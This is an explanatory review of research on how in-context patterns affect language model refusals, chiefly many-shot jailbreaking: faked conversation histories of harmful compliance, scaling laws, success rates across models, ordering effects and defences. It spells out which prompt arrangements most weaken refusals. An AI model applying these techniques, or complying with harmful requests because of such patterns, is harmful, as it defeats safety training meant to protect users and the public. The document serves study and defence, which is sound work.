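# How repeated prompt formats and in-context patterns affect language model safety behaviour

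## What are prompt formats and in-context patterns, and what does refusal training do?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and the companies behind them train the models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A model's reply depends on all the text before it, which can include a developer's instructions, earlier questions and answers, documents, and search results as well as the latest request. The prompt format is the layout of this text. An in-context pattern is a regularity in it, such as twenty questions in a row that were all answered. Safety researchers study whether such a pattern can lead a model to answer a twenty-first question that it would have refused if asked alone.

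### Tokens, roles and the context

Language models read text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. The context is all the text a model reads before producing its next reply, and every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens one request can involve. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* defines the window as covering the input, the output and any tokens the model uses for reasoning. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that during 2023 context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, the length of several novels. Prompts with hundreds of worked examples only became practical with that growth.

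A base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, has no built-in format for conversation and simply continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that may follow "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question tends to follow another. Later training teaches the model to answer "Paris" instead, adding a habit of answering on top of its original tendency to extend patterns.

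Language models continue text, so developers use a chat template to turn that into a conversation. The template is a fixed markup that shows which text comes from the system, the user or the assistant, and the markers that label each speaker are called role tags. "System" covers the developer's standing instructions, "user" the person's messages and "assistant" the model's own replies. In Lambert's worked example, the system message asks for answers in the style of a friendly pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts each message between an opening and a closing marker, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces a closing marker, and the text in between is its reply. If the user then asks whether the assistant is sure, the template writes out the whole exchange again, including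 the first reply under the assistant's tag, and opens a new assistant turn at the end.

Each model family's template sets its own special tokens, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists markers for the same logical role that have little in common across families. An effect found under one template therefore needs checking under others.

A role tag also doesn't prove who wrote the text under it. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, and developers can write them themselves. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject a half-written assistant message at the end of a conversation, but developers can still invent earlier replies. This has good uses, such as showing the model the style of answer a product needs. However, Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the ChatGPT and Claude.ai chat apps did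 not let users insert a made-up history.

### What "less careful" can mean

By default, both companies' interfaces are stateless, so the model keeps nothing between requests and the developer's program sends the full history each time. Even when OpenAI stores the conversation, it bills all the earlier tokens as input again on every turn. Providers cache intermediate results to save computing, but the reply still depends on the same text. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same at the fiftieth request as at the first.

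A language model carries over only the text in its context from one request to the next, so it does not tire as a human moderator does over a shift. Saying that a model "relaxes its scrutiny" can therefore only mean that the text before a request changes the model's response to it. In principle, this is easy to test by keeping the model and the request fixed, changing the preceding text, and comparing the replies.

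The context a model receives may not match the transcript a person sees. When a conversation nears the context limit, a service can replace its older parts with a summary. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this compaction. The summary may reduce a pattern that was clear across fifty separate turns to one sentence, or omit it.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, coined the term "in-context learning" for a change in behaviour caused by examples in the context, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a prompt might list several English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and end with one more English word for the model to translate. Each word pair is a demonstration, or shot. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations,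 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. Larger models benefited more from demonstrations. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the demonstrations or only recognises one it met in training.

Researchers soon found that demonstrations also affect a model in ways unrelated to the task. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label another. Reordering the same four reviews could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They traced much of this variation to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most frequent answer in the prompt. On a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, the model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, though a repeat was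 correct only 24.7% of the time. Recency bias is the stronger influence of examples nearest the current request, and it could outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, nearly 90% of the model's answers were "negative".

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the prompt pushes the model toward one label by putting "N/A" where the new review should go. A neutral model would split evenly, but after one negative and one positive example GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by the probability it received for "N/A". If a real review scores 58% positive and 42% negative, dividing gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer flips to negative. Across tasks, this raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which suggests that much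 of the error came from the prompt rather than from the model's grasp of the reviews.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested what the examples in a prompt contribute, using six language models and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Performance fell much further when the demonstrations listed inputs without labels or labels without inputs, and the models then did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. For these tasks, the layout of question followed by answer mattered more than whether the answers were right.

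The result has limits, some of which Min and colleagues acknowledge. On one dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points, and Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that systematically reversing labels, rather than randomizing them, hurt classification substantially. None of the tests involved free-form writing, the usual form of a harmful answer.

All of these were older models without refusal training, but Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found recency bias in three of the four current open models they tested. They also found that a model can copy the format of its demonstrations and still refuse a request. When every demonstration began with the word "Answer:", Meta's Llama-3.1-8B opened 86.9% of its refusals with the same word. Google's Gemma-4-31B almost never copied the demonstrated opening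 when it refused.

### How training produces refusals

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages, which Lambert describes in detail.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations in the chat template, adjusting its weights to make the example responses more probable. To teach refusal, they include harmful requests paired with refusals.

In preference optimisation, people or another model compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. For a harmful request, the preferred response is the refusal. One method trains a separate reward model to give each response a score *r*, so that the probability of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A score 2 points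 higher corresponds to being preferred about 88% of the time. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model's weights using the pairs, without a reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. The score can come from a reward model, under which a refusal scores higher than a harmful answer, or from a check such as whether a sum is correct. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model trained on comparisons for this step, so the stages overlap.

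Refusal training makes harmful responses less likely, but still possible. Anil and colleagues tracked a model through supervised learning and reinforcement learning and found that both lowered the probability of a harmful response to a request with no examples before it. Training that pushes a model too far toward refusal leads to over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests.

The stages also teach the model what to expect under each role tag. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), the model learns that system text is authoritative, that user text and tool results may contain anything, including harmful requests and errors, and that assistant text usually follows the rules. If so, ordinary training seldom includes contexts in which the assistant has already answered thirty harmful requests. In such a context, the pattern encourages the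 model to answer the next request, against its training to refuse.

### Measuring compliance

The simplest measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Dai and Patel compute it as 1 − (refusals ÷ total requests). They ran 1,404 harmful test requests twice each, with different demonstrations, and used a classifier to identify refusals among the 2,808 replies. If it labelled 2,527 replies as refusals, the compliance rate would be 1 − 2,527/2,808, or 10%. The classifier only detects refusals, so a vague or useless answer counts as compliance, just like a dangerous one.

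Probability gives a finer measure. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that product, so a lower NLL means a more likely response. For example, if a harmful response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the NLL is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61. If adding demonstrations before the request raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the product rises to 0.2, making the response twenty times as likely, and the NLL falls to about 1.61.

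Anil and colleagues write the general form as

NLL = E[−log P(*a*\* | *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *q*\*)]

Here *q*\* is the final harmful request and *a*\* is a particular harmful answer to it. The other *q*s and *a*s are the *n* demonstrations, and E is the average over many choices of demonstrations and final request-answer pairs. NLL can show changes too small for sampling to catch. If demonstrations raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, 1,000 sampled replies will most likely include no harmful ones in either case, but the NLL drops from 13.8 to 9.2.

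NLL also has drawbacks. It measures how likely a model is to produce one specific wording, and the model may comply in other words. Some researchers, including Ackerman and Panickssery, average it over tokens, which would turn the 4.61 above into 1.54, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. Calculating NLL requires access to the model's probabilities. Anil and colleagues lacked this access for Google DeepMind's models, so they had to leave them out of that part of their tests.

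### Different things that repeat

"Repetition" covers several situations in this research, and evidence about one of them reveals little about the others. In many-shot jailbreaking, the best-known case, a prompt contains many harmful demonstrations, examples in which the assistant answers a request it should refuse. Benign demonstrations, in which the assistant answers a harmless request, follow the same pattern of a request and a helpful answer. To test whether the two kinds are interchangeable, Dai and Patel varied the share of harmful demonstrations while keeping the total number fixed. Compliance with the final request changed with the harmful share in all four models, though only slightly in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, so the models were not responding only to how often the assistant had helped.

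A model that works as a moderator or grader may judge a batch of items in turn within one prompt, so its context fills with earlier verdicts rather than helpful answers. In *Judged in Company* (2026), sorting the same items into different batches changed 11–22% of verdicts on harm and grading tasks for the five main models. Two trivial changes, renaming the answer keys and rewording the instruction, were tested for comparison, and the larger of their effects was 4.2–8.4%. These results show that verdicts depend on the surrounding items, but not whether models become more lenient, because a changed verdict can be stricter or milder.

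An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, and it reads a history of its own actions. Unlike the demonstrations in a jailbreak, these are actions it really took, and its next step often depends on them.

Finally, context length is hard to separate from the other factors because every added example also makes the context longer. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration off at 2,000 characters to reduce differences in length. Even so, a hundred demonstrations can come to 200,000 characters. Unless the experiment includes a harmless context of the same length, a rise in compliance could come from the demonstrations' content or from the amount of text.

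## How do many examples of harmful compliance in one prompt overcome refusals?

Before 2024, researchers had shown that a few harmful demonstrations in a short prompt could lead a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Anil and colleagues used hundreds of demonstrations, testing mainly on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model.

### The original experiments

Anil and colleagues ran three kinds of test. The malicious use cases were requests for harmful help, such as with weapons or disinformation, and the demonstrations showed an assistant giving such help. The malevolent personality tests used yes-or-no questions that check for traits such as psychopathy, and the earlier answers in the prompt displayed the trait. The insult tests used harmless questions, such as one about buying a guitar, after similar questions that the assistant had answered with insults.

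For the malicious use cases, a classifier decided whether each of Claude 2.0's replies was harmful. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test replies. The share of harmful replies rose steeply with the number of demonstrations:

| Harmful demonstrations | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
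| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompt length, nearly 70,000 tokens, although the rise for discrimination had slowed. Eliciting insults took far fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256.

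Anil and colleagues describe the attack as failing entirely with 5 shots and working consistently with 256. This captures the overall trend, but the failure at 5 shots fits the malicious use cases better than the insults, which already succeeded about half the time at 8 shots. "Consistently" also overstates the results for violent and hateful requests, where most attempts still failed at 205 shots.

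Anil and colleagues ran the psychopathy questions from the personality tests on Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models adopt the behaviour, and with enough demonstrations each gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. This shows that the weakness was not limited to one company's training. However, saying "yes" to a disturbing question is a much smaller step than writing instructions for a crime. Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to only 29–64% of the malicious requests after 128 demonstrations, so the near-100% figures for the other four models do not show how often they would have written harmful instructions.

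A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with a standard scoring method. GPT-4 judged the replies. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 31% of the time. In HarmBench's original tests, the best of several other attacks that need no access to a model's weights had succeeded on the same model 2% of the time. Combining many-shot jailbreaking with other known attacks raised its success rate to about 40%. The replication shows that the result does not depend on one piece of code or one set of requests, though the group that ran it belonged to the same project.

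### A law for the effect of more examples

Anil and colleagues also measured the NLL of particular harmful responses. In every setting they tried, the average NLL followed a power law:

NLL = C *n*^(−α) + K

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, and K is the value the NLL approaches as *n* grows. C is the gap between the NLL and K at one demonstration. The exponent α sets how quickly the gap shrinks, with each doubling of *n* multiplying it by 2^(−α).

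If K is zero, taking the logarithm of both sides gives

ln NLL = ln C − α ln *n*

This is a straight line on a log-log plot. Its intercept is ln C, the starting level, and its downward slope is α, the rate at which more shots lower the NLL. If K is above zero, the line flattens as the number of shots grows.

An invented example shows why the difference between intercept and slope matters. Suppose C = 8, α = 0.3 and K = 0. With one demonstration, the NLL of a harmful response is 8, a probability of about 1 in 3,000. With 256 demonstrations, the NLL falls to 8 × 256^(−0.3), or about 1.5, and the probability rises to about 22%.

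If safety training doubles C to 16, the attacker can still reach an NLL of 1.5, but needs about ten times as many demonstrations, since 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10. This raises the number to about 2,600. If training instead halves α to 0.15, the NLL at one shot stays at 8, but reaching 1.5 takes 256², or 65,536, demonstrations.

| Invented case (K = 0) | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 16 shots | NLL at 256 shots | Shots needed for an NLL of about 1.5 |
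|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 8, α = 0.3 | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 256 |
| C = 16, α = 0.3 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.0 | about 2,600 |
| C = 8, α = 0.15 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 65,536 |

At 256 shots the two kinds of training give similar protection, and at 16 shots doubling C looks better. A flatter slope has a large advantage only in very long prompts. A developer who tests short prompts could therefore conclude that a defence works when it has only raised the number of examples an attacker needs. Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training had mostly this effect, raising the intercept while leaving the slope about the same.

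Raising K would help at any prompt length. With K = 1 in the invented example, the NLL could never fall below 1, so the probability of that response could never exceed about 37%.

These probabilities are for one specific response, so they are not success rates. The two are close for a yes-or-no question, because the harmful response is a single word, but they can be very different for a long answer. On the malicious use cases, the NLL of the chosen harmful answers stayed between roughly 400 and 560 for Claude 2.0 as the number of shots rose from 1 to 64. An NLL of 400 means a probability of e^(−400), which is effectively zero. Yet at 64 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to 14–37% of these requests, worded differently from the chosen answers.

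The useful measurement is how the negative log-likelihood (NLL) changes as examples are added. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B. They use NLL as a proxy for success because its regular curve lets them estimate what would happen with more examples than fit in the model's context window. To turn such an estimate into a compliance rate, researchers still have to sample replies and find the NLL at which the model starts to comply.

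The power law is also only an approximation. With no demonstrations at all, the formula gives an infinite NLL, which would mean that the model could never produce the response. Real models always give it some probability. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues tried a version that avoids this problem:

NLL = C (1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−α) + K

The new term *n*_c is the number of shots at which the curve starts to bend. When *n* is far below *n*_c, extra shots change little, and when *n* is far above it, the formula behaves like the simple law. This version accurately described the psychopathy results even at small numbers of shots, but Anil and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit better only because it has one more adjustable number than the simple law.

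### What makes the attack stronger or weaker

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning of harmful behaviour. They gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. The negative log-likelihood of the target answers again fell as a power law. Two curves of the same shape do not prove a shared mechanism, but if there is one, a defence that stops a model from learning harmful behaviour from examples could also stop it from learning a translation style or a data format.

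Anil and colleagues also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models generally needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful response, and their slopes were steeper. This matches Brown and colleagues' earlier finding that larger versions of GPT-3 benefited more from demonstrations, and it suggests that the problem could get worse as models improve.

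The link between size and slope did not hold on every task. Anil and colleagues tested an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on questions about common misconceptions and on school maths problems. A law in which larger models had a lower K but the same slope could describe these results, but it failed on the psychopathy questions. Whether larger models learn faster from examples or only start from a better position seems to depend on the task.

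The choice of demonstrations also mattered. In one experiment, the final requests all concerned deception. The attack failed when every demonstration came from the discrimination category, but when the demonstrations came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it did with deception examples. In most other categories, leaving out the matching topic weakened the attack, but the harmful response rate still rose with the number of examples.

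This suggests that Claude 2.0 was responding to something more general than the content of the earlier answers. Examples on one subject could come from an assistant with an unusual attitude to that subject, while varied examples fit an assistant that will answer anything. Anil and colleagues warn that a long and varied enough prompt could work as a "universal" jailbreak. The experiment is also evidence that the amount of text alone does not explain the effect, since many examples on a single mismatched topic did not work.

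The markup around the examples mattered less. Anil and colleagues altered the role tags in the insult prompts in three ways, such as swapping the user and assistant tags. The changes shifted the intercept but left the slope nearly the same. If anything, the altered prompts worked slightly better, possibly because safety training rarely includes conversations in those formats.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more mixed result when they replaced the standard role tags with made-up ones on Llama-3.1-8B. The slope did not change on the insult data from Anil and colleagues' study, but it became significantly flatter on three sets of harmful requests. The finding that changing role tags does not affect the slope may therefore be partly specific to the insult test. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Panickssery worked on both.

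### Results on newer models

Anil and colleagues held a meeting to tell many other model developers about the attack and possible defences, so companies have had time to respond. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that some models now resist it fairly well and others hardly at all.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The researchers first used maths problems. They told the model to ignore everything inside a marked section of the prompt, then filled that section with examples of a wrong behaviour, such as answering "42" to every problem. More examples made the attack more effective, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the model did more reasoning. With very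 little reasoning, the attack could also fail, apparently because the model could not work out the more complicated patterns, such as multiplying every correct answer by seven.

On harmful requests, many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on a standard set but up to 25% of the time on reworded versions of the same requests, and extra reasoning did not clearly reduce the higher figure. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because it was hard to say whether replies to many of the reworded requests broke the rules, whereas wrong answers in the maths tests were easy to identify. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that their strongest evidence for the value of reasoning comes from tasks that involve no refusal.

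*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), a later study of open-weight reasoning models, gives some reason for caution about longer reasoning as a defence, though it did not use many-shot prompts. Longer reasoning made little difference to how any of the models handled plainly harmful requests. It did help QwQ-32B resist instructions hidden in other text, with resistance rising from about 35% to about 75% when the model could use 16,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100.

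Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests before adding their own defence. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, but about 10% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with 256 demonstrations, it succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about how many demonstrations produced the figures for the two small models. In one place they give 32 for both, but in another they give 64 for Llama and say that Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5%. Whichever count is right, the attack worked far more often on these two models than on the others.

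A rate near 10% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model complies when the prompt contains no demonstrations. Dai and Patel measured this for their four models, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that the starting rates already differed widely:

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% |
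| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% |

Harmful demonstrations raised compliance by very different amounts across models. GPT-OSS-20B's rate stayed low even with 128 of them. In mixtures of 64 harmful and harmless demonstrations, Gemma's compliance was 34 to 42 percentage points above its starting rate, while Llama's was 17 points above when three-quarters of the examples were harmful. Gemma-4 came out in 2026, two years after Anil and colleagues published their study, so newer models are not necessarily safer. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that, in models that take both images and text, attacks succeeded more often as the number and share of harmful examples grew.

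These figures depend heavily on the test. Dai and Patel found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with a third of harmful requests before seeing any examples. Ackerman and Panickssery, using different requests and other language models as judges, found that it replied appropriately to 94% of one set after four harmful demonstrations. The difference between the two results is larger than the 17-point effect of the demonstrations in Dai and Patel's mixtures, so comparing rates from different studies is not a reliable way to rank models. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and they consistently show large differences between models. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Dai and Patel tested the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2026, so the low rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are only indirect evidence about those models.

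## Do repeated harmless requests make a harmful one more likely to be answered?

Ordinary conversations share part of the pattern used in many-shot jailbreaking, because the user keeps asking and the assistant keeps helping. If this repetition alone weakened refusals, a long chat about recipes or a customer-service prompt full of sample answers would make a model less safe without anyone attacking it.

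Most of the evidence suggests that repeated harmless requests don't make a model more likely to answer a harmful one. In the four models Dai and Patel tested, harmless demonstrations either lowered compliance with harmful requests or barely changed it. The exceptions include a model partway through its training, small models relying on a safety instruction in the system prompt, and cases where the earlier text has some connection to the harmful request.

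### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses about which examples affect a model's answer to a later harmful request. They write *N*_b for the number of benign demonstrations in the context and *N*_h for the number of harmful ones.

Under the total-count hypothesis, benign and harmful demonstrations both encourage a general tendency to answer, so only their total number, *N*_b + *N*_h, matters. Swapping a harmful demonstration for a benign one would therefore have no effect.

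Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only *N*_h matters. The model already answers harmless requests, so more examples of such answers add no evidence about how to treat harmful ones.

Under the joint-count hypothesis, the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations both matter. Benign demonstrations could raise compliance with harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

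Two experiments can distinguish these hypotheses. The first keeps the total number of demonstrations fixed while increasing the harmful share, and the total-count hypothesis predicts a flat compliance rate. The second keeps the number of harmful demonstrations fixed while adding benign ones. In that case, the harmful-count hypothesis predicts a flat rate, amplification predicts a rise, and dilution predicts a fall.

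### Varying the mixture

Dai and Patel ran both experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation that ended with a harmful request from one of three public test sets, and used the open classifier WildGuard to identify refusals. The benign demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of general chatbot requests. One model wrote the answers in both kinds of demonstration, which kept their style similar. Except in experiments about order, they put the benign demonstrations first and the harmful ones just before the final request.

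In the first experiment, contexts held between 4 and 128 demonstrations, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were harmful. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. For these three models, a chi-squared test, which checks whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, rejected the total-count hypothesis at every context size.

Dai and Patel reject the hypothesis for GPT-OSS too, but the evidence there is weaker. They repeated the experiment with two other sources of benign demonstrations. One was OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look sensitive. The other was harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. For example, instructions for building a bomb became instructions for building a computer. With the rewrites, GPT-OSS's compliance did not differ significantly between mixtures at any of the six context sizes. It stayed low whatever the context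 contained, so the experiment gave little evidence about which examples mattered.

For the other three models, the results held across all three sources. The rewrites resembled the harmful requests in length and sentence structure, and the OR-Bench requests resembled them in subject. Benign and harmful demonstrations therefore seem to have different effects because of whether the assistant helped with something harmful, not because of the examples' topic or style.

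### Adding benign demonstrations

In the second experiment, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. They then fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 replies from each model:

logit *P* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log(*N*_h + 1) + *b*₂ log(*N*_b + 1)

Here *P* is the probability that the model complies, and logit *P* is the logarithm of the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*). The coefficient *b*₁ measures the effect of harmful demonstrations, and *b*₂ measures the effect of benign ones. A *b*₂ of zero fits the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution.

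For example, adding 31 benign demonstrations to a context that has none raises log(*N*_b + 1) from log 1 = 0 to log 32 ≈ 3.47, using natural logarithms. For Llama, *b*₂ is −0.178, so the log-odds of compliance fall by 0.178 × 3.47 ≈ 0.62, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.62) ≈ 0.54.

| Model | *b*₂ | Odds of compliance after adding 31 benign demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 | Dilution |
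| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | × 0.96 | Not significant |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 | Slight amplification |

Dai and Patel do not state the base of their logarithm, so these multipliers are based on the natural logarithm, the usual default in statistical software. With base 10, Llama's multiplier would be 0.76 instead of 0.54, but every effect would have the same direction.

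The multipliers apply to the odds of compliance, not the compliance rate. If Llama complied 40% of the time after a given set of harmful demonstrations, adding 31 benign ones would lower that to about 26%. If GPT-OSS complied 10% of the time, the same addition would raise it to about 11%. That increase is statistically significant (p = 0.011) but too small to matter much in practice. Dai and Patel suggest, but did not test, that OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS to resist long runs of harmful demonstrations but not mixtures of harmful and benign ones. For OLMo, the reported p-value of 0.11 implies that the multiplier is plausibly between about 0.91 and 1.01, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

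The logarithm also means that the first few benign demonstrations have the largest effect. For Llama, each doubling of *N*_b + 1 multiplies the odds by about 0.88, so going from no benign demonstrations to one has the same estimated effect as going from 31 to 63.

Dai and Patel think that benign demonstrations reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona in Llama and Gemma. A simpler explanation is that benign demonstrations make the harmful ones a smaller part of the evidence in the context. Either effect would produce a negative *b*₂, and the experiment does not show which one is responsible.

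### When none of the demonstrations is harmful

The regression used only contexts with at least eight harmful demonstrations, so it measures how benign examples change the effect of an attack, which is not quite the same as measuring whether a harmless conversation weakens refusals.

The first experiment included contexts with only benign demonstrations. Dai and Patel plot the compliance rates for these contexts without printing the numbers, but other results in the paper suggest roughly where they fall. Compliance generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, so it was generally at or near its lowest when all the demonstrations were benign. For Llama, it was probably also lower than with no demonstrations. Llama complied 33.8% of the time with no demonstrations, and 10.5 percentage points less often with 64 demonstrations, a quarter of them harmful. Removing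 the remaining harmful demonstrations should lower the rate further.

The printed figures for Gemma and OLMo are not enough to tell whether an all-benign context raises or lowers compliance. Nothing in the paper suggests that benign demonstrations alone cause a large rise in compliance in any of the four models.

### The effect of training stage

The Allen Institute publishes versions of OLMo from different points in its training, which let Dai and Patel repeat the second experiment on three of them. Each version builds on the one before:

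| OLMo-3.1-32B version | *b*₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | Amplification |
| After direct preference optimisation (DPO) | −0.011 | Not significant |
| After reinforcement learning (final model) | −0.012 | Not significant |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, adding 31 benign demonstrations would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.37, so the worry that ordinary helpfulness leads to harmful compliance was justified at that stage. The effect disappeared after DPO and did not return after reinforcement learning, which lowered compliance overall.

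One possible reason is that only preference training directly compares an answer with a refusal for the same harmful request. However, the experiment cannot show whether the method or the data at that stage made the difference, and it covers only one developer's training recipe. Dai and Patel also leave open whether DPO separated refusal from general helpfulness inside the model or only changed its behaviour.

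### The order of the demonstrations

Dai and Patel compared five arrangements of 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations. Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when all the harmful demonstrations came last, and least when they came first or in the middle, with benign ones after them. Alternating or shuffling the demonstrations gave intermediate results. Putting the harmful demonstrations last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo, while compliance in GPT-OSS barely changed.

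Putting the harmful demonstrations at the start or in the middle gave almost the same result. The outcome depended on whether any of them were close to the final request, the same recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in film-review labels.

The effect of order was especially clear when few demonstrations were harmful. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time if the harmful ones came last, but 22–32% in the other arrangements. Its rate with no demonstrations was 22.4%, so placing benign turns after the harmful ones removed much of the attack's effect. Llama complied 19.7% of the time with the harmful demonstrations first and about 16% with the two kinds mixed. Both rates are well below its 33.8% rate with no demonstrations, even though the context contained 16 examples of harmful compliance.

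When three-quarters of the demonstrations were harmful, the advantage of putting them last shrank. Gemma even complied slightly more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%).

The contexts in the regression placed the benign demonstrations first, where recency bias gives them the least influence, so the dilution seen in Llama and Gemma might be stronger if the harmless turns came just before the harmful request. Chen and colleagues use the same bias as a defence by appending a single example of a refusal at the end of the prompt.

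### Copying a format without complying

A run of similar answers can teach a model both whether to help and how to phrase its reply. To separate these effects, Dai and Patel used mixtures of 64 benign and harmful demonstrations in which every answer began with either the neutral "Answer:" or a phrase expressing willingness to help. They then checked whether the model's reply to the final harmful request began with the same phrase.

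Llama copied the format largely regardless of whether it complied. It copied "Answer:" into most of its refusals. When the demonstrations used the willing phrase instead, it began 51.5% of its refusals with that phrase, expressing willingness to help and then declining. Across all the mixtures, Llama copied the neutral phrase in 86–92% of its replies while its compliance varied by 27.5 points, so its copying was a poor guide to whether it would help.

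Gemma, by contrast, began 52.1% of its compliant replies with the willing phrase but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo fell between the two, copying the phrase in 54–70% of compliant replies and 15–18% of refusals. GPT-OSS usually gave a standard refusal that did not follow the format.

Dai and Patel conclude that refusal overrides formatting in Gemma but is separate from it in Llama. Their conclusion describes the behaviour well, but they did not confirm it by examining the models' internal activations.

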